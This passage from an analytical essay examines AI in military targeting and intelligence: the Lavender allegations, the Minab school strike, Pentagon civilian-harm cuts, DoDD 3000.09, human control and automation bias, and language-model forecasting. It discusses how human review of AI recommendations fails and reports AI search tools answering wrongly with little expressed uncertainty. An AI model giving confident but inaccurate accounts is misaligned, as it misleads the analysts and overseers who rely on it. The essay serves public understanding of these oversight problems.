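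The claims about Lavender are more contested. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one point marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. They said the army approved its use after checking a sample of its results and finding about 90 percent of them correct. They also said that, early in the war, commanders accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and more than 100 in strikes on some senior ones.

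If the first two figures are right, about 3,700 people on the list had little or no connection with an armed group. That isn't an estimate of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list, and it may have attacked some of them for other reasons.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently and that officers assess proportionality for each strike. The denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described using machine learning to find Hamas members during the 2021 fighting, though he also said that people made the decisions.

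No public evidence connects particular deaths in Gaza to either system. The alleged limits of 15 or 20 civilians have little to do with AI, since commanders could have set the same limits for a list compiled by hand. In December 2024 a New York Times investigation reported that an order from the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk the lives of up to 20 civilians in a strike. That supports the officers' account of the limits but not their account of Lavender. If the officers are right about both, the software supplied the names, and the army's rules greatly increased the danger to people living near those targeted.

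### AI in the 2026 war against Iran

The US military has been more open about using AI in Iran, but not about the details. Cooper confirmed that AI tools sift data for the campaign but didn't name any, according to DefenseScoop. In a Bloomberg story republished by Jewish World Review, his spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, said that AI does the initial screening so that analysts can concentrate on verification. Senior officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) went further, saying that Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose the weapons.

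The role of AI at Minab is much less clear. By 11 March, a preliminary US investigation had found that American forces hit the school, probably because of outdated target data (The New York Times, 2026). President Trump had suggested that Iran might be to blame. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited sources who said that people had made the mistake. The site was a Revolutionary Guard compound that had probably been on a US target list for years. Analysts missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, and either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Software that compares old images with new ones might have caught the changes, but reviewers normally used it only when they had already noticed something odd.

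The Decoder adds that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. Some targeting experts therefore want software to check every target against services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person.

In September, Bloomberg reported a different emphasis, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. They listed overreliance on AI among the causes of the strike, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the findings, but its title makes AI sound like the only cause.

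| Claim | Who made it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| US forces used AI to process data for the campaign | Cooper, publicly | Confirmed |
| Maven identified priority targets | Senior officials | An official account, without a figure for how many |
| A US missile hit the school because of old data | Officials describing an unpublished investigation | Consistent reports, but no formal US admission by July |
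| Reliance on AI contributed | Officials involved in a later Pentagon review | Reported, but Albergotti's sources disagree |
| Maven selected the school | Nobody has shown this; Democrats in Congress asked Hegseth about it | Unknown |

The later account deserves more weight because it came from people involved in the review, but both accounts rely on anonymous officials. They may also be compatible, since analysts could have let the record go out of date years ago and planners in 2026 could have trusted a fast system that presented it as a current target. An AI check could have prevented the deaths of the children in Minab even if too much trust in AI contributed to them.

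No published figures show how many of the 13,000 targets AI proposed, how many of those were wrong, or how many civilians died as a result. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September nevertheless worried that people can't verify targets fast enough (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### The Pentagon's civilian harm programme

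The US once had a plan for catching errors like the one at Minab. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after analysts mistook an aid worker for a terrorist. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a new approach in January 2022, in the Department of Defense's *Improving Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response*. The full plan followed in August 2022, with 11 objectives and 133 actions, according to DoD Inspector General (2026). Regional commands hired staff to study civilian life around possible targets. Red teams, which challenge planners' assumptions, were to look for mistaken identifications. The Pentagon also set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and began building a database of civilian harm.

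By February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the objectives and partly completed the other four. But commands struggled to hire qualified people, and the committee in charge took until December 2024 to decide which offices were responsible for each action.

Hegseth then considered cutting the civilian-protection programme. According to ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), he regarded its focus on civilians as "woke" and at odds with "maximum lethality". The Army's acting secretary gave a more practical reason, that the programme was redundant. This argument has some merit, since the law already requires precautions and military lawyers already review targets. But Hegseth has also fired the military's top lawyers, which makes legal review a less reassuring substitute for the programme.

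Hegseth asked the commanders for their views, and none wanted to abolish the programme. Nine chose the smallest cut on offer, which would remove 65 percent of the staff, and two asked to keep the whole programme. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets, but it still lost nearly all its team.

| | Before the cuts | Afterwards |
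|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | Just under 200 people | About two dozen, some part-time |
| Central Command | 16 in ProPublica's account, 10 in The Intercept's | 1 |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 |

The Army also stopped paying for the database and the red-team instructors. The Inspector General concluded that the Pentagon "may not comply" with a civilian-harm policy that federal law requires. The Pentagon's policy chief did not agree that the department needed a plan to ensure compliance.

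*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) cites current and former officials who said the administration had also widened the categories of target and lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that the US sent nobody when a group of Western governments it had helped found met at NATO headquarters in September 2026 to discuss protecting civilians.

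Officials in Bloomberg's September report listed the cuts as one cause of Minab, but an official in a CNN story carried by KEYT said the failures went back years, to a time when the programme was growing or didn't yet exist. A fully staffed red team might have found the school, though nobody can be sure it would have checked that one address among thousands.

The Pentagon may partly reverse its cuts. In April 2026 its policy chief proposed restoring 70 full-time posts, and the commanders supported him. The whole effort had cost about $80 million a year, a tiny share of the defence budget.

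### Counting the dead

Congress requires an annual report on civilians killed by US forces. For 2025 the Department of War counted 153 dead and 243 injured, all in three air strikes on Yemen that April. The total for 2024 was two dead and two injured, according to Al-Monitor (2026). One strike killed 80 people at a port and another killed 68 at a migrant detention centre. Human Rights Watch (2026) wants both investigated as possible war crimes.

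The Pentagon counts a death if it concludes that US forces "more likely than not" killed a civilian. Its assessors have the advantage of secret intelligence and footage that outsiders never see. But the units involved did not interview witnesses or visit any of the three sites, because the areas were contested. The total excludes another 15 incidents in Yemen that were still under assessment in February 2026.

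Independent counts for the same campaign are higher, though they differ from one another. The Yemen Data Project counted at least 238 civilians killed, according to The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026), and the British monitoring group Airwars at least 224. A longer study, Mwatana for Human Rights' *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026), found 213 killed between December 2023 and May 2025.

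Some of the biggest differences in civilian death counts come from deciding who is a civilian. The Pentagon excludes people who have lost their protection by taking part in hostilities. It found no civilian deaths in its 2025 attacks on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific, which killed more than 120 people. The administration calls the dead "narcoterrorists", while The Intercept calls them civilians and points out that the government has offered no evidence.

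The Department of War's memo *Credible Information for Public Communications Regarding Casualty and Fatality Figures* (June 2026) bars officials from publicly citing as authoritative any casualty figures from groups that the US designates as terrorists, from governments those groups control, or from anyone relying on such figures. If no credible figure exists, officials must say that they can't provide an assessment, and must not estimate one. The memo's stated reason is that such groups inflate or hide deaths for propaganda, and some surely do. But the rule also covers health ministries in places such as Houthi-held Yemen, where few others can count the dead. Because the rule applies to public statements, any assessors the department has can still examine those figures internally.

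The report on the Iran war is due next. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents of civilian harm in that war. In May, Cooper told senators that his command had one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions.

### Whose lives each measure counts

A force can improve one measure of safety while more people die, because each measure leaves somebody out.

| Measure | Counts | Leaves out |
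|---|---|---|
| Accident rates under MIL-STD-882 | Anyone a system harms by accident | People its operators meant to hit |
| Proportionality | Civilians expected to die in one attack | Enemy fighters, and the total over many attacks |
| The Pentagon's annual report | Civilians it accepts that US forces killed or injured | US personnel and contractors, people it classes as fighters, undecided cases |
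| A military's own casualty list | Its own people | Everyone else |

Harm prevention includes protecting a force's own troops, which can conflict with protecting civilians. Suppose a crew sees what may be a missile launcher beside some houses. Firing now would kill three civilians on average. Waiting ten minutes for a better look would reduce that to 0.5, but there is a 10 percent chance that the launcher would fire first and kill 20 sailors. On average, waiting would save 2.5 civilians but result in the deaths of two sailors. A commander who values all lives equally should therefore wait, while one who values a sailor's life more than 1.25 times as much as a foreign civilian's should fire.

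Philosophers disagree about that number. Michael Walzer argues that soldiers must accept some extra risk to spare civilians. The Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin argued in 2005 that a state's duty to its own soldiers comes before its duty to civilians in territory it doesn't control. Many governments probably act on the second view without stating it.

The conflict is often smaller than this example suggests. Officials from the Joint Staff and the commands told the Inspector General that cutting the civilian harm programme also increased the risk to American troops. A missile that hits a school has not hit the enemy, and civilian deaths can prolong a war by turning local people against the force that caused them.

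Uncrewed systems could reduce the conflict further. A drone can fly close to the launcher and look again without risking a crew. This removes a common reason for firing too soon, and may be the best argument that military AI can protect civilians. It also removes a reason for not going to war, since a government that expects few deaths among its own forces may order strikes for which it would never have risked pilots.

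## Safety as human control

A government that sends a drone instead of a pilot still needs somebody to decide when it fires. People who equate safety with human control want that person to understand what the weapon is about to do, to be able to stop it and to answer for the result. They think force is dangerous whenever nobody is in a position to refuse to use it. Some of them also expect people to make better decisions than machines, but their position doesn't depend on that.

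Most armed forces that use AI say they keep humans in control. This can mean quite different arrangements, some of which leave the human very little to do.

### Approving, supervising and setting limits

A person can control a weapon by approving each attack, by watching the weapon and stepping in when necessary, or by setting limits before it starts. People usually call the first arrangement a human "in the loop" and the second a human "on the loop". Most people would call the weapon fully autonomous if a commander only sets limits in advance, although choosing the area, the hours and the type of target is still a form of control.

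| Form of control | What the person does | What it depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Accepts or refuses each attack | Enough time and information to refuse | Anduril's Altius drone, as the company described its use in 2023 |
| Supervision | Watches, and halts an attack that looks wrong | A visible error and time to stop it | Phalanx in automatic mode |
| Limits in advance | Chooses the area, duration and type of target | Surroundings that stay as the commander expected | Israel's Harpy drone, which hunts enemy radars |

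The same weapon can move from one row to another. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that the Altius drone can find and track targets by itself and that Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop". But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. An army using the drone could remove that step by changing its procedures, and outsiders might never know.

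Approving each attack takes a lot of people. If 100 drones reach their targets within ten minutes and each decision takes 30 seconds, the decisions take 50 minutes of work, so the force needs at least five operators. For 1,000 drones, it would need 50. Supervision needs fewer people, but they have to spot a bad attack among many good ones.

Limits need no one's attention after launch, and they can reduce risk more than one might expect. Suppose civilian vehicles enter the search area at a rate of v per hour, the weapon searches for t hours, and it mistakes a fraction e of those vehicles for targets. The average number of wrong attacks is

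v × t × e

With 20 vehicles an hour, a two-hour search and an error rate of 1 percent, the expected number of wrong attacks is 0.4. Cutting the search to 15 minutes reduces it to 0.05. But if refugees start using the road and traffic rises to 400 vehicles an hour, even the 15-minute search produces one wrong attack on average, and nobody is watching to stop it.

### Judgment and control

The US Department of Defense's current directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many other governments and campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. According to The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, 42 states backed it in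 a joint statement during UN talks in September 2025.

"Appropriate" is deliberately vague. Just Security notes that American diplomats explained in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances in which a weapon operates. Judgment can also come before the strike. A commander who launches a Harpy over enemy air defences has judged that the radars there are military, even though nobody will approve the final dive. "Control" suggests human involvement that lasts until the weapon hits, although many supporters of the phrase would accept tight limits set beforehand.

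In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for human control to be meaningful, which they call tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system responds to the reasons its users ought to care about. For example, an attack on a truck should stop if the truck turns out to be carrying wounded people. Tracing means that at least one person who designed or used the system understood what it could do and knew that they would be responsible for it. A carefully limited autonomous weapon could meet both conditions. A system that requires human approval might meet neither if an exhausted officer clicks "approve" without understanding the recommendation.

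| | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" in the directive | "Meaningful human control" as supporters commonly understand it |
|---|---|---|
| Designers | Build controls that trained operators understand, with clear ways to switch functions on and off; make the weapon stop or ask if it can't keep to the intended time and area | Do the same, and make the weapon predictable enough for its users to foresee what it will attack |
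| Commanders | Follow the law of armed conflict, safety rules and rules of engagement; use the weapon only as approved | Know enough about the target and its surroundings to judge the particular attack |
| Operators | Train until they understand the weapon's abilities and limits | Have the time, information and authority to refuse or stop an attack |

The left column is official policy, while the right column has no agreed text, so its supporters can disagree about what it requires. The directive is more detailed than its critics sometimes suggest. Its weakness is that it sets no minimum for the "appropriate" level of judgment, so a future Pentagon could decide that a single decision to switch the weapon on is enough for some weapons.

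### Reviews and exemptions

The Pentagon first issued the directive on 21 November 2012. Its stated aim, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, was to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", or attacks on people or things commanders didn't intend to hit. So the policy was partly about reliability from the start. When the Pentagon replaced it on 25 January 2023, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks said the new version would help the US lead in "not only developing and deploying new systems, but also safety", according to the department's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*.

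The 2023 version added the department's ethical principles for AI and a working group to support reviews, and clarified which office does what. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office in charge of the revision, told reporters it was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) also saw no radical change, and called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

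Some of the smaller changes matter. The 2012 text barred an armed drone that lost its radio link from picking new targets by itself. The 2023 text omits this rule, though a drone built to pick new targets in that situation would count as autonomous and so need the stricter review. The definition of an autonomous weapon also changed "human operator" to "operator", but the glossary defines an operator as a person.

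Autonomous weapons that aren't exempt need approval twice. Before formal development, the Pentagon's heads of policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment, accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets, and has a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before troops receive the weapon, the same group must approve it again, with the head of acquisition in place of the head of research. This time they must see test results and evidence that operators understand the weapon and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

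| Treatment | Systems |
|---|---|
| Two senior reviews | Autonomous weapons outside the exemptions; approved weapons whose software, mission, surroundings or targets later change substantially |
| Exempt from senior review | Semi-autonomous weapons; supervised weapons that protect crewed bases and vehicles, or deployed drones, by attacking equipment such as incoming missiles; non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming |
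| Outside the directive | Cyber capabilities, mines, unguided munitions, unarmed platforms and anything that isn't a weapon system |

Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The 2012 exemption covered the defence of crewed bases and vehicles. The 2023 version extended it to deployed drones, so one uncrewed system may now fire automatically to protect another.

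The directive sets out how officials can approve weapons that attack without further human input, and Horowitz said in 2023 that it doesn't prohibit any particular weapon. Many people think it bans autonomous weapons, a misreading that Lawfare found both inside and outside the Pentagon. In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That may be true of American practice, but not of the directive's text. As of 2019, no weapon was publicly known to have gone through the senior review.

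The text may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so it isn't clear whether the Pentagon has finished the update or what it changes. Meanwhile, the Pentagon wants a new command for drones and robots to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

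### When the targeting software is the weapon

Under the directive, software that only recommends targets probably isn't a weapon system. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, argue in *Defining Autonomy* that this leaves out the most important part of modern warfare. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by its ability to "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Software that combines sensor feeds, chooses a target and sends a drone to hit it does that, even if the drone itself is simple. Bondar and Mande therefore want the definition to cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets, whether it is inside a munition or commands one.

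Bondar and Mande want the US to experiment with autonomy now and aren't trying to slow it down. They cite Ukraine, where it can take three to six people to hit one target with one small drone. Ukraine's Delta software already shows commanders where drones are and helps them coordinate. They expect such software to make more of the decisions eventually, and they want the rules to apply when it does.

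Their argument seems right for software that can launch an attack. But they also propose a much broader test, writing that the directive would cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill". Maven would meet that test whenever its recommendations led to a strike, even if a person approved every one. A database with an outdated entry for a school might meet it too. Limiting the directive to software that can launch an attack would leave out most of the software armies use today. Under the broader test, though, almost every update to that software could go to three very senior officials, which would soon take up nearly all their time.

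Just Security favors clarifying the existing terms. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. Suppose a commander sends a swarm of drones after one formation, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive 20 minutes later. If the drones then search for tanks one by one, it isn't obvious that a person has selected the targets.

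### Whether a reviewer makes the system safer

Adding a person should catch some of a machine's mistakes. If the machine is wrong in a fraction e of cases and the reviewer catches a fraction c of those errors, the share that gets through is

e × (1 − c)

If a machine errs in 10 percent of cases and a human reviewer catches 80 percent of those errors, errors remain in 2 percent of cases. If automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough checking, cuts the catch rate to 20 percent, errors remain in 8 percent of cases.

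| Errors remaining per 1,000 recommendations | No reviewer | Reviewer catches 80% | Reviewer catches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine wrong 10% of the time | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Machine wrong 5% of the time | 50 | 10 | 40 |

A more accurate machine can therefore make the whole system worse. If engineers halve the machine's error rate and the reviewer becomes less attentive in response, the number of errors that get through could double from 20 to 40. The reviewer has to catch more than 60 percent of the new machine's errors to improve on the old result, which is hard to sustain when only one case in 20 contains a mistake.

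Reviewers can also reject correct recommendations, which in air defence could mean letting a real missile through. They can catch only the errors they can see. An analyst who checked the target at Minab against the same outdated database would have approved it.

Time pressure makes these problems worse. Some of the Israeli officers who described Lavender said they spent about 20 seconds on each recommendation, although the army disputes their account. Checking 37,000 names at that speed would take one person about 206 hours. At 20 minutes each, it would take more than 12,000 hours, or roughly six working years. An army that wants to use the whole list needs many analysts or has to accept quick checks.

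The Cove describes a hypothetical Australian commander who has 90 seconds to approve a strike that an ally's software has recommended with a confidence score of 0.94. The military lawyer gets 30 of those seconds. The article suggests that the lawyer first ask whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI". It also suggests a second approver for riskier strikes and a warning label on recommendations from recently updated models. These ideas are sensible because they give the reviewer information the machine didn't supply, but they remain proposals, and a second approver who sees the same screen may add little.

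*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports an experiment on automation bias with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the US, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft, received advice from a human or an AI, and could then change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most. The task's difficulty and how competent the adviser was said to be also made a difference.

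If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short course on AI could make an operator worse at catching errors than no course. But Horowitz and Kahn did not randomly assign participants' level of knowledge, so something else about the moderately informed group might explain its trust. The participants were also ordinary adults looking at pictures, and no one's life depended on their answers. The newer *What is Human in Judgment?* is more encouraging about military personnel, but an officer who has to justify every refusal in writing will probably refuse less often.

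### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army and Navy both use air-defence systems that can fire automatically, but have managed them differently. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing its two crew, and later a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Scharre recounts both accidents in *Army of None*. Patriot's software misclassified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew accepted the classification. Before the second accident, the system displayed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. A command post ordered the launchers to be ready, and because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired.

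Researchers at CSET compared Patriot with the Navy's Aegis in 2024. The Army had largely relied on Patriot's automatic operation and taught crews to trust it. Aegis crews choose among several modes, and the captain approves rules in advance for which threats the ship may fire at automatically. Both systems offer automatic and manual operation, so the comparison suggests that training and habits can matter as much as the software.

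Patriot and Aegis are hard to compare directly because Patriot batteries in Iraq operated under skies full of friendly aircraft, while a ship usually faces less traffic. Aegis ships have also shot down aircraft by mistake, including in the Vincennes and Gettysburg incidents. Telling operators to trust the system less would help prevent errors like those of the Patriot crews, who believed incorrect information from their system. But it could make errors like the Vincennes crew's more likely, because that crew overlooked correct information from Aegis.

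### Dignity and responsibility

Some people think it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill a person, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier would. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand told NOTUS that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm".

One argument for human control rests on dignity. Christof Heyns, then a UN investigator of unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a machine can't understand what it means to take a life, so letting it make that decision treats the victim as an object to process. A human soldier may be cruel, but can also recognise another person and hold fire. Critics usually object that artillery shells don't recognise anyone either. Defenders can answer that a person aimed the shell, but a person also chose where to launch an autonomous drone. The dignity argument therefore seems strongest against weapons that pick out individual people, and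 weaker against those that attack radars or missiles.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow makes another argument, based on responsibility, in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argues that a just war requires that someone can fairly be blamed for wrongful deaths. If an autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime, its programmers may not have been able to foresee it, its commander may not have been able to prevent it, and nobody can punish the machine. Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon is wrong. Critics reply that a commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable weapon is to blame for taking that risk. This seems a good answer for reckless commanders, but it works less well for a careful one whose weapon passed every test and then did something nobody had imagined.

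In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) describes a mistake he made while leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. In August 2009, about 20 hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm where the enemy was. He authorised his men to fire, and they wounded two fellow Rangers. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions in the evidence might have helped, but he still opposes letting AI make the decision in close combat.

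His reasons are partly practical. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and he doubts that software can reliably distinguish these cases. But he accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there are fewer bystanders. Someone who objected only on grounds of dignity couldn't make that exception, because enemy pilots and sailors have dignity too.

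If machines become more accurate than soldiers, insisting on human control for moral reasons would mean more civilian deaths. Suppose soldiers would kill 100 civilians by mistake in a campaign and autonomous weapons would kill 50. The 50 additional victims might reasonably have preferred the machine. Supporters of human control can accept the worse outcome, as societies do when they refuse to convict people on statistics alone. Their stronger reply is to doubt that anyone would know these numbers before the war, since it is so hard to test weapons for battle.

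### Jammed links and short warnings

The military case against constant human control begins with the radio link that most drones need to an operator. Bondar and Mande point out that jamming, hills or distance can cut this link and leave the drone useless. A drone that can finish the attack alone doesn't have this weakness. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia began using such a weapon, the V2U, in February 2025. Just Security cites reports that the V2U can find, choose and attack targets without an operator, while Bondar and Mande consider it the closest anyone has come to full autonomy but not yet fully autonomous.

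Human approval can also be too slow. If a ship's radar detects a low-flying missile 25 kilometres away, the missile arrives in about 83 seconds at 300 metres a second, or about 28 seconds at 900. A crew might be able to approve shots at one missile in that time, but probably not at twenty, so requiring approval could get sailors killed.

These arguments are strongest for defence against missiles, where the targets are fast, distinctive and uncrewed. The directive exempts roughly this kind of defence from senior review. The arguments are weaker for a drone used against soldiers in a town, because it can usually turn back if it loses its link, though it then misses its target. Operators can also choose a target before the link drops and let the drone complete that one attack. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 worked somewhat like this, with operators selecting targets on Russian airfields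 and drones that could continue towards them if the signal failed.

An army whose drones turn back whenever jamming prevents a human from approving an attack will lose some battles to one whose drones attack anyway, so the pressure to give up human approval will grow as jamming improves. Commanders can still keep some control by limiting where, when and what the drones may attack, with stricter limits where there are civilians.

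### Nuclear launch

Governments have come closest to agreeing on human control where nuclear weapons are concerned. In 2022 the US, Britain and France committed to keeping humans in control of decisions to use them. In its Nuclear Posture Review that year, the US promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A bill before the Senate in 2026 would forbid the US military to let AI make that decision.

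The usual military objections to human control are weaker for nuclear launch decisions. A state whose submarines can survive an attack doesn't need to retaliate within seconds, and a mistaken launch would be far worse than a late one. A promise to keep humans in control is also easy to make, because no government openly wants to hand the decision to a machine.

It matters a great deal which part of the decision the promise covers. A president may have only minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles. If AI has assessed the radar data, estimated the enemy's intentions and ranked the options, the president is in much the same position as any other reviewer of AI output, and nobody has measured how often such reviewers catch errors. The Nuclear Posture Review's wording is better on this point than the statement by Biden and Xi, because it includes the information that leads to the decision.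 A pledge that covered only the launch would have allowed the Soviet Perimeter system, which left the launch to a junior officer.

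## What safety means in intelligence work

A president deciding whether a missile warning is real depends on intelligence, as did the planners who chose the targets at Minab. Most intelligence officers produce judgements, such as "this country is probably building a bomb", rather than firing weapons. Those judgements protect or hurt people only through what others do with them.

All four senses of safety therefore change in intelligence work. Reliability means basing assessments on good sources and expressing no more certainty than those sources support. Harm prevention includes protecting people who wrongly come under suspicion. Human control depends on laws that authorise the spying, auditors who check it and analysts who can reject the software's output. Deterrence means making adversaries believe they are being watched. Mistakes are also harder to notice than an accidental gunshot, because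 a wrong assessment can look exactly like a right one for years.

### Putting numbers on words

Readers may take "probable" to mean anything from slightly more likely than not to nearly certain. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, once suggested that its staff use "possible" for 20 percent confidence and "probable" for 80 percent. By 2005 it was telling them to choose words they were comfortable with and could defend, according to *Write Right* (2005), an item in the internal newsletter SIDtoday.

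The 18 US intelligence agencies now share a scale. It comes from Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the agencies.)

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
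| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement are, not how likely the event is. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, but have low confidence that a missile test is likely if the only evidence is one rumour. The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. But it doesn't define "high" or "low" confidence, so two agencies may use the words differently.

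Analysts must also describe their sources, including each one's access, possible motives and age, and distinguish what a source reported from their own assumptions. In 2002 US agencies judged that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, largely on the word of a defector code-named Curveball, who later admitted lying. Software that summarised several reports based on his story could easily have made his claims appear to come from several sources. Federal News Network reports that a newer standard also covers how to cite open-source and commercial data, including AI-powered services.

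Good sourcing is visible as soon as someone reads the assessment, but accuracy takes longer to check. If analysts are well calibrated, about 70 percent of the events to which they give a 70 percent chance will happen. One failed forecast proves little, since three in ten should fail. With n independent forecasts of this kind, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is about

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / n)

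Twenty forecasts give a margin of error of 20 percentage points, and reducing it to five points takes about 320 forecasts. Many intelligence questions are never answered. Nobody may learn whether a foreign leader who held back had intended to attack, and a good warning can look wrong because someone acted on it and prevented the attack.

### Language models as analysts

Forecasting is the easiest part of this work to test, because researchers can choose questions that will soon have answers. ForecastBench, a running test from the Forecasting Research Institute, includes questions about armed conflict. It uses the Brier score, which is the average of

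(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. In the first results, from 2024, superforecasters (people with excellent records) scored 0.096. The best model scored 0.122, about the same as the general public. By October 2025 the best model scored 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081, on a scale that the institute had adjusted for difficulty. It projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026, so the best ones may already be as good.

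A good forecast is less useful to an analyst who can't tell where it came from. In March 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether eight AI search tools could identify news articles and their publishers from extracts. Across 1,600 queries, more than 60 percent of the answers were wrong, and the answers seldom expressed uncertainty. In a larger study that October, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists grade about 3,000 AI answers to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers and serious sourcing problems in 31 percent.

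Both studies tested products that are now more than a year old, and newer ones probably do better. But the graders could look up the original article, while intelligence analysts often can't check their sources. An analyst who gets a summary of 400 intercepted calls may have no time to listen to them, and an enemy may have planted some of the calls. Legislation catalogued in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, calls for ODNI to tell Congress whether the standards give analysts enough guidance on using AI.

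### Ten million people and a hundred threats

Agencies also use software to flag people as possible threats, and a very accurate system can still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags. Suppose an agency screens 10 million people, of whom 100 are real threats, with software that detects 99 percent of the threats and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else. The software would flag 99 real threats and about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in 100 would be right.

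In general, if T is the number of threats, N the number of innocent people, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

d × T / (d × T + f × N)

| False-alarm rate | Real threats flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99 | About 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 99 | About 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 99 | About 100 | 50% |

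Even with a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, only about half of the flags would be right. Screening only people whom investigators already have reason to look at helps much more. Suppose there are 10,000 such people, of whom 50 are threats. The original software would flag about 50 real threats and ten innocent people, so 83 percent of its flags would be right. But it would miss the 50 threats outside that group, which is the best argument for screening everyone.

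A second check can help if it uses different evidence. An independent check that clears 99 percent of the innocent would reduce 10,000 false flags to about 100. But if each check takes ten hours, the agency needs about 50 people for a year. If it has only five, they will have to rush, and automation bias will probably lead them to approve flags they should reject.

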